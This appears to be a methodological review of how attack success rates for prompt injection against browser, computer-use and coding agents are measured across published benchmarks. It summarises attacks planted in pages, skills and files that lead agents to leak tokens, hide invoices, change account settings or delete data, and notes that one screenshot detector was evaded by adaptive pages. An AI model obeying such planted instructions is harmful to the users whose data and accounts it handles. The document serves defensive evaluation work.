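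For attacks planted in web pages, the paired task also tests the attacker's action instead of the user's task. Passing it shows that the agent can click the download button when asked, but not that it can finish the user's original task or would come across the injection while trying. Wu and colleagues note in their stage-by-stage log analysis that a stage can look safe simply because the agent hasn't yet reached the adversarial element. Some runs counted as defence successes may therefore be ones in which the agent never encountered the injection. The pairing corrects for agents that can't carry out the attack, but testers still need to log whether the agent reached the injection in each run.

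Across six open-source harness configurations and seven models, the ASR for all three kinds of attack combined was 32.55%. This is higher than the overall ASR would be, because the denominator excludes capability failures. The ASR for prompt injection alone was 33.54%, which includes the control pages with no injected text. Two commercial systems had lower rates for prompt injection, 14.29% for Gemini Computer Use and 16.67% for Claude Computer Use.

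Wu and colleagues report the ASR only with the exclusions. For the two harnesses whose task completion rates they state, multiplying the reported ASR by the completion rate gives the ASR without exclusions. These figures again pool all three kinds of attack.

| Harness | Task completion rate | ASR over all tasks (calculated) | ASR without capability failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 61.33% | 12.4% | 20.24% |
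| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.25% | 35.8% | 41.99% |

The exclusions raise Agent-E's ASR by almost two thirds and Skyvern 2.0's by about a sixth. Agent-E still has the lower ASR, but by a smaller margin. About 44% of the failed attacks on Agent-E were capability failures, compared with 23% for Skyvern 2.0, so counting every failed attack as a successful defence would overstate Agent-E's defences much more than Skyvern 2.0's.

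Weak ability can also make an agent less safe, and no exclusion corrects for that. In one deceptive-design task, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It recognised the field as risky and left it empty. The attack still succeeded, partly because the agent didn't notice that the form had gone through. It filled in the form repeatedly, came to treat the field as necessary, and finally entered the number.

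### How much one clean run proves

Wu and colleagues ran each task once per configuration. To check stability, they repeated the whole benchmark three times with two of the models, and the results had an average standard deviation of only 1.73 percentage points. But the exclusions depend on the outcomes of individual tasks, which can change between runs even when the total stays steady.

Hashmi and colleagues trained a web agent against injections in a simulated web. Before training, its clean completion rate over three repeats of 150 form-filling tasks was 74.89%, with a standard deviation of only 1.39 points. But results on individual tasks varied more. The agent completed 95 tasks in all three repeats, 22 in none, and the other 33 in one or two. For those 33 tasks, more than a fifth of the total, the result of a single clean run would have depended on which repeat the tester used.

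Hashmi and colleagues also matched clean and attacked runs of the same task. They ran each of seven versions of the agent, from before, during and after training, against three attackers they had trained. This gave 9,449 pairs in which a language model had judged both runs.

| | Task completed under attack | Task failed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed clean | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Task failed clean | 5.5% | 16.6% |

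The outcome measured here is whether the user's task failed, which doesn't show whether the attacker gained anything. The attacker in this work only has to stop the agent from completing its task. In 13.4% of the flips from completed to failed, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. For example, the simulator might respond to the agent's click on the submit button with a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent would report this to the user.

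These pairs also don't show whether the agent encountered an injection. The exact marker the attacker asked for was visible in under 0.5% of the attacked runs, but the simulator rewords injections, so a missing marker usually doesn't prove that the injection was missing. (When a much larger model, Kimi-K3, wrote the attacks in a separate test, the marker appeared in 72% to 81% of runs.) However, in about a quarter of the attacked runs, the attacker never requested an injection at all. The 48.9% of pairs in which the agent completed the task both times therefore can't count as resistance.

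The table still helps separate the effect of an attack from ordinary failure. The agent failed 45.7% of the attacked runs, but in more than a third of those cases it had also failed the clean run. A tester who looked only at the attacked runs could blame the attack for failures that would have happened anyway.

The flips from failed to completed, 5.5% of pairs, give a minimum for how many flips from completed to failed are due to chance. An injection written to stop the agent is unlikely to help it, so most flips from failed to completed must come from ordinary variation between runs. Two clean runs of each task would produce at least as many of these flips, since no attack would hold the agent back in the second run. They would produce equally many in the other direction, because two clean runs are interchangeable. At least 5.5 of the 29.1 points would therefore have appeared without an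 attack, and the attack accounts for at most 23.6.

The same flips also show that one failed clean run is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. Among the pairs in which the agent failed the clean run, it completed the task in the attacked run 25% of the time.

This kind of noise also biases the WebTrap Farm formula upward. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 100 tasks, and the agent fails one paired task in four by chance. Of the 80 failed attacks, 20 are excluded as capability failures, while all 20 successes stay. The ASR rises from 20% to 25% although the agent's resistance hasn't changed. With $a/(a+c)$, chance failures remove successes and defences in the same proportion, so the rate stays at about 20%. Wu and colleagues found that their differences between harnesses persisted even under extreme relabelling of the capability failures, but each harness's ASR could still be inaccurate.

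### How many clean runs to do

Whether an agent counts as able to do a task depends on how many successful attempts the tester requires. In Hashmi and colleagues' work, the untrained agent completed 128 tasks at least once in three attempts, 114 at least twice, and 95 all three times. Each threshold leaves a different set of tasks, so the same attacks could give a different task-conditioned ASR under each.

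A short run of successes is weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. If the agent completes the task in all of $k$ independent clean runs, the 95% lower limit on its true success rate is $0.05^{1/k}$. Three successes in a row therefore rule out only rates below about 37%. Five in a row are needed to show that the agent succeeds more than half the time, and 14 to show that it succeeds at least 80% of the time. Three failures in a row are equally weak evidence that the agent can't do the task, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%.

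Few testers will run every task 14 times, and they don't have to if they avoid a pass mark. They can weight each task by the share of clean runs that the agent completes, $\hat p_i$:

$$\text{weighted ASR} = \frac{\sum_i \hat p_i A_i}{\sum_i \hat p_i}$$

If each task is weighted by the share of clean runs in which the agent completes it, a task completed in two of three runs counts as two thirds of a task. This weighting estimates the same quantity as a single clean run per task but with less noise, and one unlucky failure no longer removes a task completely. Three to five clean runs per task is a reasonable compromise. The weights should come only from clean runs, so that the attack can't affect how much each task counts.

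A lenient grader can undo the benefit of the repeats. A language model judged that the untrained agent completed 74.89% of the clean tasks in the simulated web, but the agent completed only 25.56% in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form. The gap arose partly because the browser rejected malformed actions that the simulator had accepted, and because the simulator could display values that the agent had never entered. No version of the agent tested in the browser passed the check on tasks that required choosing the cheapest option that met every condition, although the language model accepted 40% to 58% of the agent's simulated attempts at such tasks. A tester who used those verdicts to decide which tasks to keep would include many that the agent couldn't do.

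### Choosing the tasks in advance

A tester can also use clean runs to remove tasks before any attack begins. Hashmi and colleagues do this while training their attacker. They run the agent several times on each proposed task and keep the tasks it completes at least half the time. Then they collect a second set of clean runs and drop any task with no success in that set, to guard against tasks that passed the first screen by chance. Without a screen, the attacker would waste effort on tasks the agent fails anyway.

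Screening tasks in advance saves money, but it would remove proportionally more of the hard ones, because the untrained agent completed 83.0% of the easier tasks and 63.4% of the harder ones. If harder tasks on real sites also take the agent through more pages, the screen will remove some of the tasks with the most opportunities for injection. The screen also goes out of date as the agent improves. After training, the number of tasks the agent completed in all three repeats rose from 95 to 108, and the number it never completed fell from 22 to 15.

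Checking that an agent can do the user's task doesn't guarantee that it will read the injection, because some tasks, such as the GitLab comment in WASP, can be completed without reading it.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chose its tasks differently, picking 47 whose workflows could plausibly carry an attack and building 155 attacks on them. It tests command-line coding agents, not browser agents. The attacks are in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, and in the files around them. Under attack, the nine combinations of agent and model completed between 17.4% and 42.6% of the tasks. Choosing tasks this way avoids favouring easy ones, but many failed attacks will involve agents that couldn't have done the task anyway, and only runs without an attack can identify those cases.

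If a tester screens tasks, she should set the screening rule before seeing any attack results and report how many tasks it removed. Running the attacks on the full list is also worthwhile, since a real attacker won't avoid tasks that are hard for the agent.

### Keeping only the attacked runs that finish the user's task

Conditioning on completion under attack measures only how often the agent is compromised in runs where it still finishes the user's task. Users may miss these compromises, since someone who gets the comment she asked for has little reason to check her account settings. On a subset of 60 attacks, Jin and colleagues compared clean and attacked runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. Full completion of the user's task fell from 50.0% to 31.7% under attack, but some attacks succeeded in runs that fully completed the task, so the successes weren't merely a by-product of the agent failing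 at it.

However, this rate has a serious flaw as a general measure of security. It excludes any attack that keeps the agent from finishing the user's task, even if the attacker gets everything he wanted. In the boiler example, an agent might save the stranger's email address and stop without commenting. The attack has succeeded completely, but the run is excluded because the user's task is unfinished.

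Whether a successful attack counts toward the task-conditioned ASR (under attack) depends on the attacker's goal, as two attacks from SkillSafetyBench show. In one, the user wants answers from a set of company files, and a planted instruction makes the agent attach a secret session token to the answers. The agent can do both, so a successful attack may well count. In the other, the user wants a list of fraudulent invoices, and a planted note leads the agent to leave some of them out. This attack succeeds by spoiling the user's task, so if the grader requires a complete list, no successful attack can count, and the task-conditioned ASR is zero however often the note works.

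Counting only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task can exclude most of the successful attacks. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to write text that makes injections more effective. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack. In one small test, they applied attack text developed against another model to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using eight pairs of user task and attacker's goal. On average, the attacks succeeded in 55.8% of runs, and the agent completed the user's task in only 6.7%, compared with 50.0% without an attack. Counting only completed runs would therefore exclude at least 88% of the successful attacks, since at most 6.7% of runs could be both completed and compromised.

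If the tester counts only attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task, the attack affects which runs are counted. An agent that abandons the user's task whenever an injection diverts it will look safer than one that obeys the attacker and then finishes the task, even if both obey equally often. The tester can avoid this by keeping only the tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.

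Counting only runs in which the agent completed the user's task also shrinks the sample. In the 60-attack comparison, a 31.7% completion rate leaves about 19 runs. Across all 155 attacks, Codex completed the user's task in about 66 runs with GPT-5.5 but only about 27 with MiniMax-M2.7, and the completed tasks may differ between the two models.

A safer measure of hidden compromises is the share of all attacked runs in which the agent both completed the user's task and achieved the attacker's goal, $\sum_i A_i U_i / N$. It still leaves out disruptive attacks, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for the agent's overall vulnerability.

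### Reporting utility next to the attack rate

Reporting ASR alongside the task completion rate discards no runs, and it can reveal agents whose low ASR may come from inability. In Jin and colleagues' results, Claude Code with GLM-5.1 and Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 both had an ASR of 33.5%, but under attack the first completed 37.4% of the user's tasks and the second only 17.4%. The two may therefore differ in resistance despite their equal ASRs. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had a much lower ASR, 15.5%, and completed 40.0% of the tasks, so its low ASR is unlikely to come from general inability.

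Utility under attack can't replace clean utility in such comparisons. A completion rate of 17.4% under attack could mean that the agent was weak to begin with or that the attacks disrupted a capable agent.

By comparing clean utility with utility under attack, a tester can also detect damage that ASR misses. Chen and colleagues, following AgentDojo, report all three measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.45% of the user's tasks without an attack and 20.44% under a hand-written attack called Tool Knowledge, a drop of 28 points. The ASR was 15.49%. Even if every successful attack stopped the agent from completing a task it would otherwise have completed, more than 12 points of the drop came from runs in which the attacker failed.

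A definition of utility under attack should specify whether it counts runs in which the attack also succeeded. Chen and colleagues count them. With their trained attack on GPT-4.1-nano, utility under attack was 60.38% and ASR was 47.97%. These add up to more than 100%, so in at least 8% of runs the agent completed the user's task and also achieved the attacker's goal. A stricter measure would count only runs in which the agent completed the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. From the published figures, that rate could be anywhere between 12% and 52%.

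In the same tests, utility sometimes rose under attack. GPT-5-nano went from 80.41% to 90.20%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 75.00% to 98.52%. Chen and colleagues explain that they rewarded their attack-writing model when the agent completed the user's task as well as when it achieved the attacker's goal, so the model learned to write attacks that still let the agent finish the task.

Selection probably also explains part of the increase. The method can try up to 260 versions of an attack on each task and stops when one satisfies both aims, so the agent gets many more chances to complete the user's task than in a single clean run. When Chen and colleagues removed the training and picked the best of many samples, GPT-5-nano's utility on the banking tasks was 87.50%, the same as with the full method. When they reused finished attack text on new kinds of task without further search, utility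 fell below the clean rate for all five models. A fair comparison would give the agent the same number of attempts with and without the attack.

Side-by-side rates also can't show how often the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same run. If $u$ is utility under attack and $s$ is the overall ASR, the task-conditioned ASR (under attack) can lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{\max(0,\; s+u-1)}{u} \;\le\; \text{task-conditioned ASR (under attack)} \;\le\; \frac{\min(s,\; u)}{u}$$

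For Codex with GPT-5.5 in SkillSafetyBench, $s$ is 41.8% and $u$ is 42.6%, so attacks could have succeeded in anywhere from 0% to 98% of the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. A tester can show the exact share by publishing four counts of attacked runs: those in which the agent achieved both goals, only the user's, only the attacker's, or neither. If she also splits each count by whether the agent completed the same task in a clean run, a reader can calculate every rate in this section except the weighted one, which requires the clean results for each task.

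## Separating diversion from completion of the attacker's goal

Overall ASR also doesn't show when an agent obeys an injection but can't finish the attacker's task. For example, an agent might follow the stranger's post to the account settings, then click the wrong fields until it runs out of steps.

Reporting two success rates helps testers find agents that often start pursuing the attacker's goal but rarely complete it. The strict rate counts only runs that end with the goal complete, while the relaxed rate counts every run with diversion, meaning that the agent started to pursue the goal. An agent with a high relaxed rate and a low strict rate is easy to mislead, but it either can't finish the attacker's task or tends to drop it partway.

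### Diversion and completion in WASP

Evtimov and colleagues designed WASP to measure both diversion and completion of the attacker's goal. They wrote 21 attacker goals, 12 for the GitLab copy and nine for the forum. The goals range from downvoting a post to deleting a project or making the attacker's account an owner of it. They combined each goal with two simple user tasks, such as upvoting a post, and with two forms of injection, which gives 84 cases. One form states the attacker's instructions in plain text. The other is a link to the page where the attacker wants the agent to act, with the instructions written into the web address.

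A fixed rule determines strict success by checking the final state, for example whether the user's data reached the attacker's server. GPT-4o judges diversion from the agent's reasoning and actions, classifying the agent as pursuing the attacker's goal, not pursuing it, or refusing outright. An agent that only seems confused counts as not diverted.

The agents date from 2025, and newer models have since superseded them. These are five of the 13 configurations:

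| Model and harness | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | Completed, as a share of diverted (calculated) | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tool calling, system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
| o1, tool calling, developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full desktop | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 60.7% |
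| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's 0% strict success rate is much better evidence that it is a weak agent than that it resists injections. It started to follow the injection in 45 of the 84 cases and completed the user's task in only 25. So there must be at least 14 cases in which the judge saw no diversion and the agent still failed at something as simple as an upvote.

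The two o1 rows differ only in where the harness's description of the available tools appeared in the model's input. Moving it to the developer message cut the number of diverted runs (relaxed success) from 72 to 49, but the number of completed attacks (strict success) only fell from 14 to 13. Someone who looked only at relaxed success would therefore call this a large improvement.

It therefore matters which rate people quote. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), which studies social engineering attacks on web agents, cites WASP as finding attack success rates between 16% and 86%, but those are the diversion rates. The completion rates ran from 0% to 17%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the relaxed criterion on WASP, which counts diversion as success, to err on the side of caution. It reports that no attack succeeded against its defence, Prudentia. This is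 a stronger result than a zero under the strict criterion, because an agent that is diverted but can't finish the attack would pass the strict test and fail the relaxed one.

### What happens after diversion

Evtimov and colleagues labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand to find out why so few attacks finished. They tested all 21 attacker goals with a single user instruction and marked whether each action helped the attacker, the user or neither. In nearly half the runs, the agent's first action after encountering the injection helped the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it became confused and did something irrelevant while its written reasoning showed it was still trying to carry out the attack. They concluded that the main obstacle to these attacks was the agent's limited ability, which is what they mean by "security by incompetence".

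In one recorded run, the user wanted a comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection sent the agent to the profile settings to make the user's profile public. The agent opened the settings page, but its harness passed it only the current page, the current address and the user's request, so it no longer had the attacker's instructions. It went back to the user's task but couldn't find the issue, whose address it had also lost, so it completed neither the task nor the attack. A harness with a longer memory might have let the agent finish one or both.

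The labelled sample is small, and it contains recoveries as well as mistakes. A diverted agent may return to the user's task because it has recognised the trick, which is late resistance, or because it has forgotten the injected instructions, which is luck. Both lower the rate of completion given diversion, so that rate reflects a mixture of inability to complete the attacker's goal, forgetting and late recognition.

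The choice of metric affects which attack looks more dangerous. With o1, link injections diverted the agent in 97.6% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in 9.5%, while plain-text injections diverted it in 73.8% and achieved the goal in 23.8%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, link injections diverted the agent in 81.0% of cases and never achieved the goal. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen the whole web address and so missed the instructions in it. For both models, a tester who chose attacks by diversion rate would have picked the attack less likely to succeed.

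An agent can also be too weak for its results to mean anything. Evtimov and colleagues tried o1 in a different harness, VisualWebArena, but it didn't follow the output format that the harness needs to turn text into browser actions. It failed basic tasks even on clean pages, so they excluded it. Had they included it, o1 would probably have looked like one of the safest agents tested in VisualWebArena, despite having the highest diversion rate in the table.

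### How the difficulty of the goal changes the rate

The same agent can have very different strict success rates depending on how much work the attacker asks of it. Liao and colleagues tested this with computer-use agents on 864 examples, in which injections in a forum, a chat program or a shared drive were meant to cause damage on the user's own computer. They used scripts to check for strict success and GPT-4o to judge whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal at any point, which gives the attempt rate.

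| Agent | Attempt rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, ignoring its requests for confirmation | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The two computer-use versions of Claude swap places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks than its predecessor but completed more of them. (These ASRs are high partly because Liao and colleagues ran each example three times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded. If runs are independent, an attack that works one time in five would pass that test 49% of the time.)

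Most of the gap between attempts and successes comes from the harder goals. Attacks on the integrity of the user's system often needed only one command, such as deleting a folder. GPT-4o attempted 94.0% to 98.2% of these, depending on the platform, and completed 90.5% to 95.2%. Attacks on confidentiality required the agent to find a file, copy its contents and send them out through a website. No agent completed one through the forum or the shared drive, although GPT-4o attempted 88.3% and 73.3% of them, respectively. In the chat program, where sending takes fewer steps, GPT-4o attempted all of them and completed 30.0%.

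A benchmark of theft goals, spread evenly over the three platforms, would therefore have given GPT-4o a strict success rate of about 10%, compared with more than 90% for a benchmark of attacks on integrity. Liao and colleagues confirmed beforehand that every agent could finish the users' ordinary tasks, such as installing a program. That check doesn't explain why the thefts through the forum and the shared drive all failed, because an agent that can install a program may still be unable to smuggle a file out through a forum.

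In *ANGLER*, GPT-4o clicked on injected content at nearly the same rate on the YouTube copy (65.0%) and the Walmart copy (65.4%), but ASR was 43% on YouTube and 22% on Walmart. Of the 39 attacker goals on Walmart, 37 need ten or more actions, while none of the YouTube goals do. Goal length probably explains some of the difference in ASR, but the sites differ in other ways, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two ASRs were almost equal, at 9% and 8%.

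### Newer agents

By late 2026, some agents rarely took even the first step. *ANGLER* tests eight models in one harness on nine simulated websites, with an attacker that revises its injections after each run. Most attacks through web pages have two parts. Injected content on the first page is meant to make the agent click a button or link, and more text on the page that opens is meant to make it complete the attacker's goal. Clicking the registered button or link counts as engagement. A program checks the site's final state to determine strict success.

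The overall figures for pop-ups, 52.4% clicked and 17.1% successful, hide enormous differences between models:

| Model | Clicked the pop-up | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked about equally often, but the attack succeeded against GPT-4o three times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely gave up the attacker's goal after clicking than lacked the ability to complete it, because the two models completed similar shares of the ordinary tasks when no attack was present (62.2% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

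For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures in the table are also the highest click rates for any of the four kinds of page injection. An inability to carry out the attacks doesn't seem to explain these figures either. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest completion rate on ordinary tasks, 78.4%. Attacks succeeded against it 32.5% of the time when the attacker's text was appended to the user's request, a much stronger position than a web page. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was at least as vulnerable to such text. Both models can therefore carry out many of the attackers' goals, but mostly didn't when the instructions came from a page.

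Dividing the published average ASR by the average click rate does not give a valid completion rate, because the ASR includes direct attacks, which involve no click. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the averages are 15.2% and 1.9%, which would give a completion rate of 800%. Completion given diversion is only meaningful when both counts come from the same runs.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* divides the attack more finely, scoring three events. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses pop-ups with a single button that opens a fake sign-in page, opens a page asking for permission, or downloads a file. Diversion, defined more narrowly here than elsewhere in this section, means the agent reached the attacker's page. Engagement means it tried to interact with that page. Compromise means it typed text on the sign-in page, granted the permission, or requested the file.

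A browser agent running the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, with no defence, reached the attacker's page in 100% of runs and interacted with it in 84.7%. The compromise rate was higher, at 89.3%, because it also counts downloads, which have no attacker's page. The attack succeeded in all 180 download runs. In the other 360 runs, the agent interacted with the page in about 305 and was compromised in about 302, so once it interacted with the page, it almost always completed the attacker's goal. The contrast with WASP probably has a lot to do with the goals, since typing into a form or pressing "Allow" is far easier than exporting a project.

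The separate scores also locate the point at which a defence works. A computer-use agent protected by SnapGuard, which looks for injections in screenshots, reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of runs and never interacted with it, because the detector raised an alarm there first. Yet the compromise rate was 24.3%, all of it from downloads, which succeeded in about 73% of cases. From the 24.3% alone, nobody could tell that the detector stopped every sign-in and permission attack and let most downloads through. (It didn't hold up for long. When the attacker adapted the pages to the detector, engagement rose to 83.3%.)

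### Telling resistance from inability

*BrowseSafe++* separates two kinds of attacker's goal. For an answer-only goal, the agent just has to tell the user what the attacker wants her to hear. For a state-changing goal, it has to use its tools to alter something in the test environment. These are the rates for the attacker who could revise the injection:

| Model | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals |
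|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% |

Claude Sonnet 5's overall ASR was 30.66%, which implies that roughly 70% of the tasks had answer-only goals. If only half had, the same agent's ASR would have been about 24%.

The gap between 40.57% and 7.90% could mean that Claude Sonnet 5 is more careful when an action has consequences, or that it is bad at using the tools in this environment. After accepting the instruction, an agent has more chances to fail in a state-changing attack than in an answer-only attack, which hardly has a completion stage because the agent can finish by writing a sentence.

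The results for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 make it less likely that Claude Sonnet 5 was unable to complete the state-changing goals. Both models reached about 90% on them, so the goals are achievable with the tools provided, and it would be surprising if a much newer model couldn't manage them. This evidence is indirect, though, because a model can be strong in general and still format a particular tool call badly, as o1 did in VisualWebArena.

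A control run without the injection, like the paired tasks in WebTrap Farm, would give a more direct answer. In the boiler example, the user would ask the agent to change the email address on her account to another one she owns. For a theft goal, she would ask it to send a dummy file to a colleague. The site, tools, harness and step limit would stay the same.

Suppose an injection diverts an agent in 60 of 100 exposed runs, and the agent completes the attacker's goal in 12 of those 60, or 20%. If the agent completes the same goal in 19 of 20 control runs where it is openly requested, lack of ability explains little of the 48 failures, and the agent is probably dropping the attacker's goal or losing track of it. If it completes the goal in only 4 of 20 control runs, lack of ability could explain all 48 failures, and a better model or harness might turn most of the 60 diversions into successful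 attacks.

In the control, the user's request stays in the model's context for the whole run, but an injection may disappear when the agent leaves the page. An agent whose harness has no memory can therefore pass the control and still be unable to follow an injection. The agent may also refuse the user's request or ask for confirmation, especially if the request is to delete something. The tester should record this as caution, separately from failed attempts.

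Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, ran a simpler control for a defence that turns outside text into an image before the model reads it. To check whether models might ignore instructions in images because they can't read or act on them, the researchers gave six models one instruction at a time, as text or as an image. The models followed nearly all of the instructions in both formats. When a text instruction and an image instruction conflicted, every model favoured the text, by a factor of 2 to 300. This is good evidence that poor reading doesn't cause the preference. But the instructions were requests such as replying with a given word, so the control doesn't show that the models could carry out a long attack from an image.

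### How to code the runs in which the attack failed

Overall ASR groups all failed attacks together. Liao and colleagues sorted the failures by hand for 50 attacks to which agents had proved especially vulnerable, in runs where the agents had to find the injection themselves.

| Outcome | Operator | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.6 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 5 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
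| Agent identified the injection as an attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Agent ignored the injection | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A safety or permission check stopped the run | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent tried and failed | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent failed to navigate to the injection | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Run ended suddenly | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 Opus both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, but the attacks on them fail for different reasons. Of the 25 failed attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 failed because the agent got lost or couldn't finish, while Claude 4.6 Opus recognised the attack in all 25 of its cases. More attacks would probably succeed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet if it navigated better, whereas Claude 4.6 Opus had no failures of this kind.

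Runs in which the agent asks the user for approval are the hardest to classify. Operator asks before important actions and when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues count an attack as blocked if Operator asks while carrying out the attacker's goal, which assumes that the user is attentive and refuses. They also tested Operator with a user who always approves. Across the full benchmark, ASR was 7.6% under the first assumption and 30.9% under the second. Real users presumably fall between the two, so a tester should count runs that end in a question separately and report the ASR under both assumptions.

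An attack success rate (ASR) of zero can hide cases where the agent was diverted but didn't complete the attacker's goal. In *Render Before Reading*, turning the text into an image cut the ASR of GPT-5.4 mini from 75.0% to 0.0% on a test with user-supplied documents. The attack counts as successful if the model issues the tool call that the attacker wanted, with any arguments. An agent that told the user about the requested transfer and offered to make it would therefore score the same as one that ignored the request, even though the user might well accept the offer. The criterion also counts a transfer to the wrong account as a success, although the attacker gets nothing. Stronger attacks still succeeded in up to 17.8% of cases.

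Timeouts need their own category too. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests tool-using agents, stops any run that exceeds a length limit and scores both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. If an agent sent the attacker a password and then kept working until it hit the limit, the attack would still be scored as failed. A defence that makes runs longer could therefore lower ASR by causing more timeouts. To limit the problem, the study excludes tasks that can exceed the limit with the undefended model, but a defended model may still exceed it on others. It's better to check whether the attacker's goal has been met when the run stops, whatever the reason for stopping. For some attacks, a timeout is itself the goal, since *When Bots Take the Bait* lists endless loops that use up an agent's resources among the known threats.

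Invalid actions and crashes provide almost no evidence about whether an agent resists injection. The tester should repeat these runs if the test setup caused the failure and report them separately if the agent did. Dropping them without saying so changes the reported ASR. Liao and colleagues give Claude 4.5 Opus an ASR of 83%, based on 38 successes in 46 runs, while the other agents have 50 runs each. If the four missing runs had counted as failed attacks, the ASR would be 76%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, leaving out the ten runs that ended suddenly would raise the ASR from 60% to 75%.

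An agent that seems to have ignored the injection may not have read it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* reduces this doubt by changing the user's task in WASP. The agent has to read the issue and post one of two comments, depending on whether the issue mentions serious data loss. If it posts the right comment and does nothing for the attacker, it has very probably read the text around the injection and continued with the user's task.

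A tester should not count a warning as resistance without checking what the agent did next. In 74.15% of the cases in *BrowseSafe++* where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the attack when asked separately to classify the page.

### Errors in measuring diversion

Clicks are easy to record and don't depend on anyone's judgement, but a click doesn't always mean the agent accepted the attacker's instructions. Each pop-up in AdaptiveVPI has just one button, so an agent that is only trying to close the pop-up may press it and end up on the attacker's page. There, even a click on empty space counts as engagement. The compromise measure is also broad for sign-in pages, because it counts any typed text, even if the agent never submits it.

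A diverted agent may type an address, send a message or change a setting because of something it read, without clicking the planted button. In *ANGLER*, attacks hidden in ordinary page content succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2.2% of runs, although it never clicked the registered link. If only clicks counted as diversion, the formula for overall ASR would not hold for those runs, because it requires every success to come from a diverted run. The tester can fix this by counting any action towards the attacker's goal as diversion, with clicks as one kind of evidence.

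A missing click or an odd action can be equally hard to interpret. On AdaptiveVPI's pages, a pop-up offering a browser extension worked much less well than the others against a computer-use agent based on the model Muse Glimmer. In 65 of 87 runs without a defence, the agent's first action was to press a key instead of clicking. This was a sensible way to avoid the attack if the key closes the pop-up, but a mistake that happened to protect the agent if the key does nothing.

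Model judges can recognise diversions that don't involve a particular click, but they make their own errors. The judge in WASP relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, so an agent that explains little may look less diverted than one that explains more. It also counts confused agents as not diverted, although some agents in the hand-labelled runs were trying to help the attacker but clicked the wrong things. A judge that reads the whole record also reads the injection, which may mislead it. For this reason, Liao and colleagues use scripts to check strict success, but their attempt rate still depends on a model.

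A judge's errors matter most for agents that are rarely diverted. Suppose an injection diverts an agent in 20 of 1,000 runs. A judge that catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980 would report about 47 diversions, or 4.7% instead of 2%, and more than half of them would be false. When diversion rates are as low as those of the newest models, a person should read every run the judge flags and a random sample of the runs it clears.

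Checks of the final state can miss harm that the agent later reverses. *ANGLER* records whether the attacker's goal was met at any point, but counts an attack towards ASR only if the goal is still met at the end. That is reasonable for a goal such as adding an item to a shopping basket. But if an agent changes the email address on an account and changes it back a minute later, the attacker may already have used the new address to reset the password. For goals like this, the strict criterion should be whether the harmful state ever occurred.

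## Starting the agent at the injection or making it navigate there

Calculating success among exposed runs only works if there are enough of them, and a weak agent may produce very few. A tester can avoid this problem by making it certain, or nearly certain, that the agent reaches the injection. In the boiler example, she could open the stranger's post in the browser before the agent takes over, instead of starting the agent on the forum's front page.

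A decoupled evaluation starts the agent at the injection point, while an end-to-end evaluation starts it where the user's task would normally begin. In an end-to-end run, testers can make the agent likely to encounter the injection by choosing carefully where to plant it.

### Skipping the navigation

Liao and colleagues added decoupled evaluation to their tests of computer-use agents to avoid GPT-4o's navigation failures. A script first plants the injection, for example by writing it into the forum's database. The test software then performs a fixed series of actions to open the page containing the injection, and the agent takes over. All the results on their 864 examples come from such runs, each limited to 10 steps.

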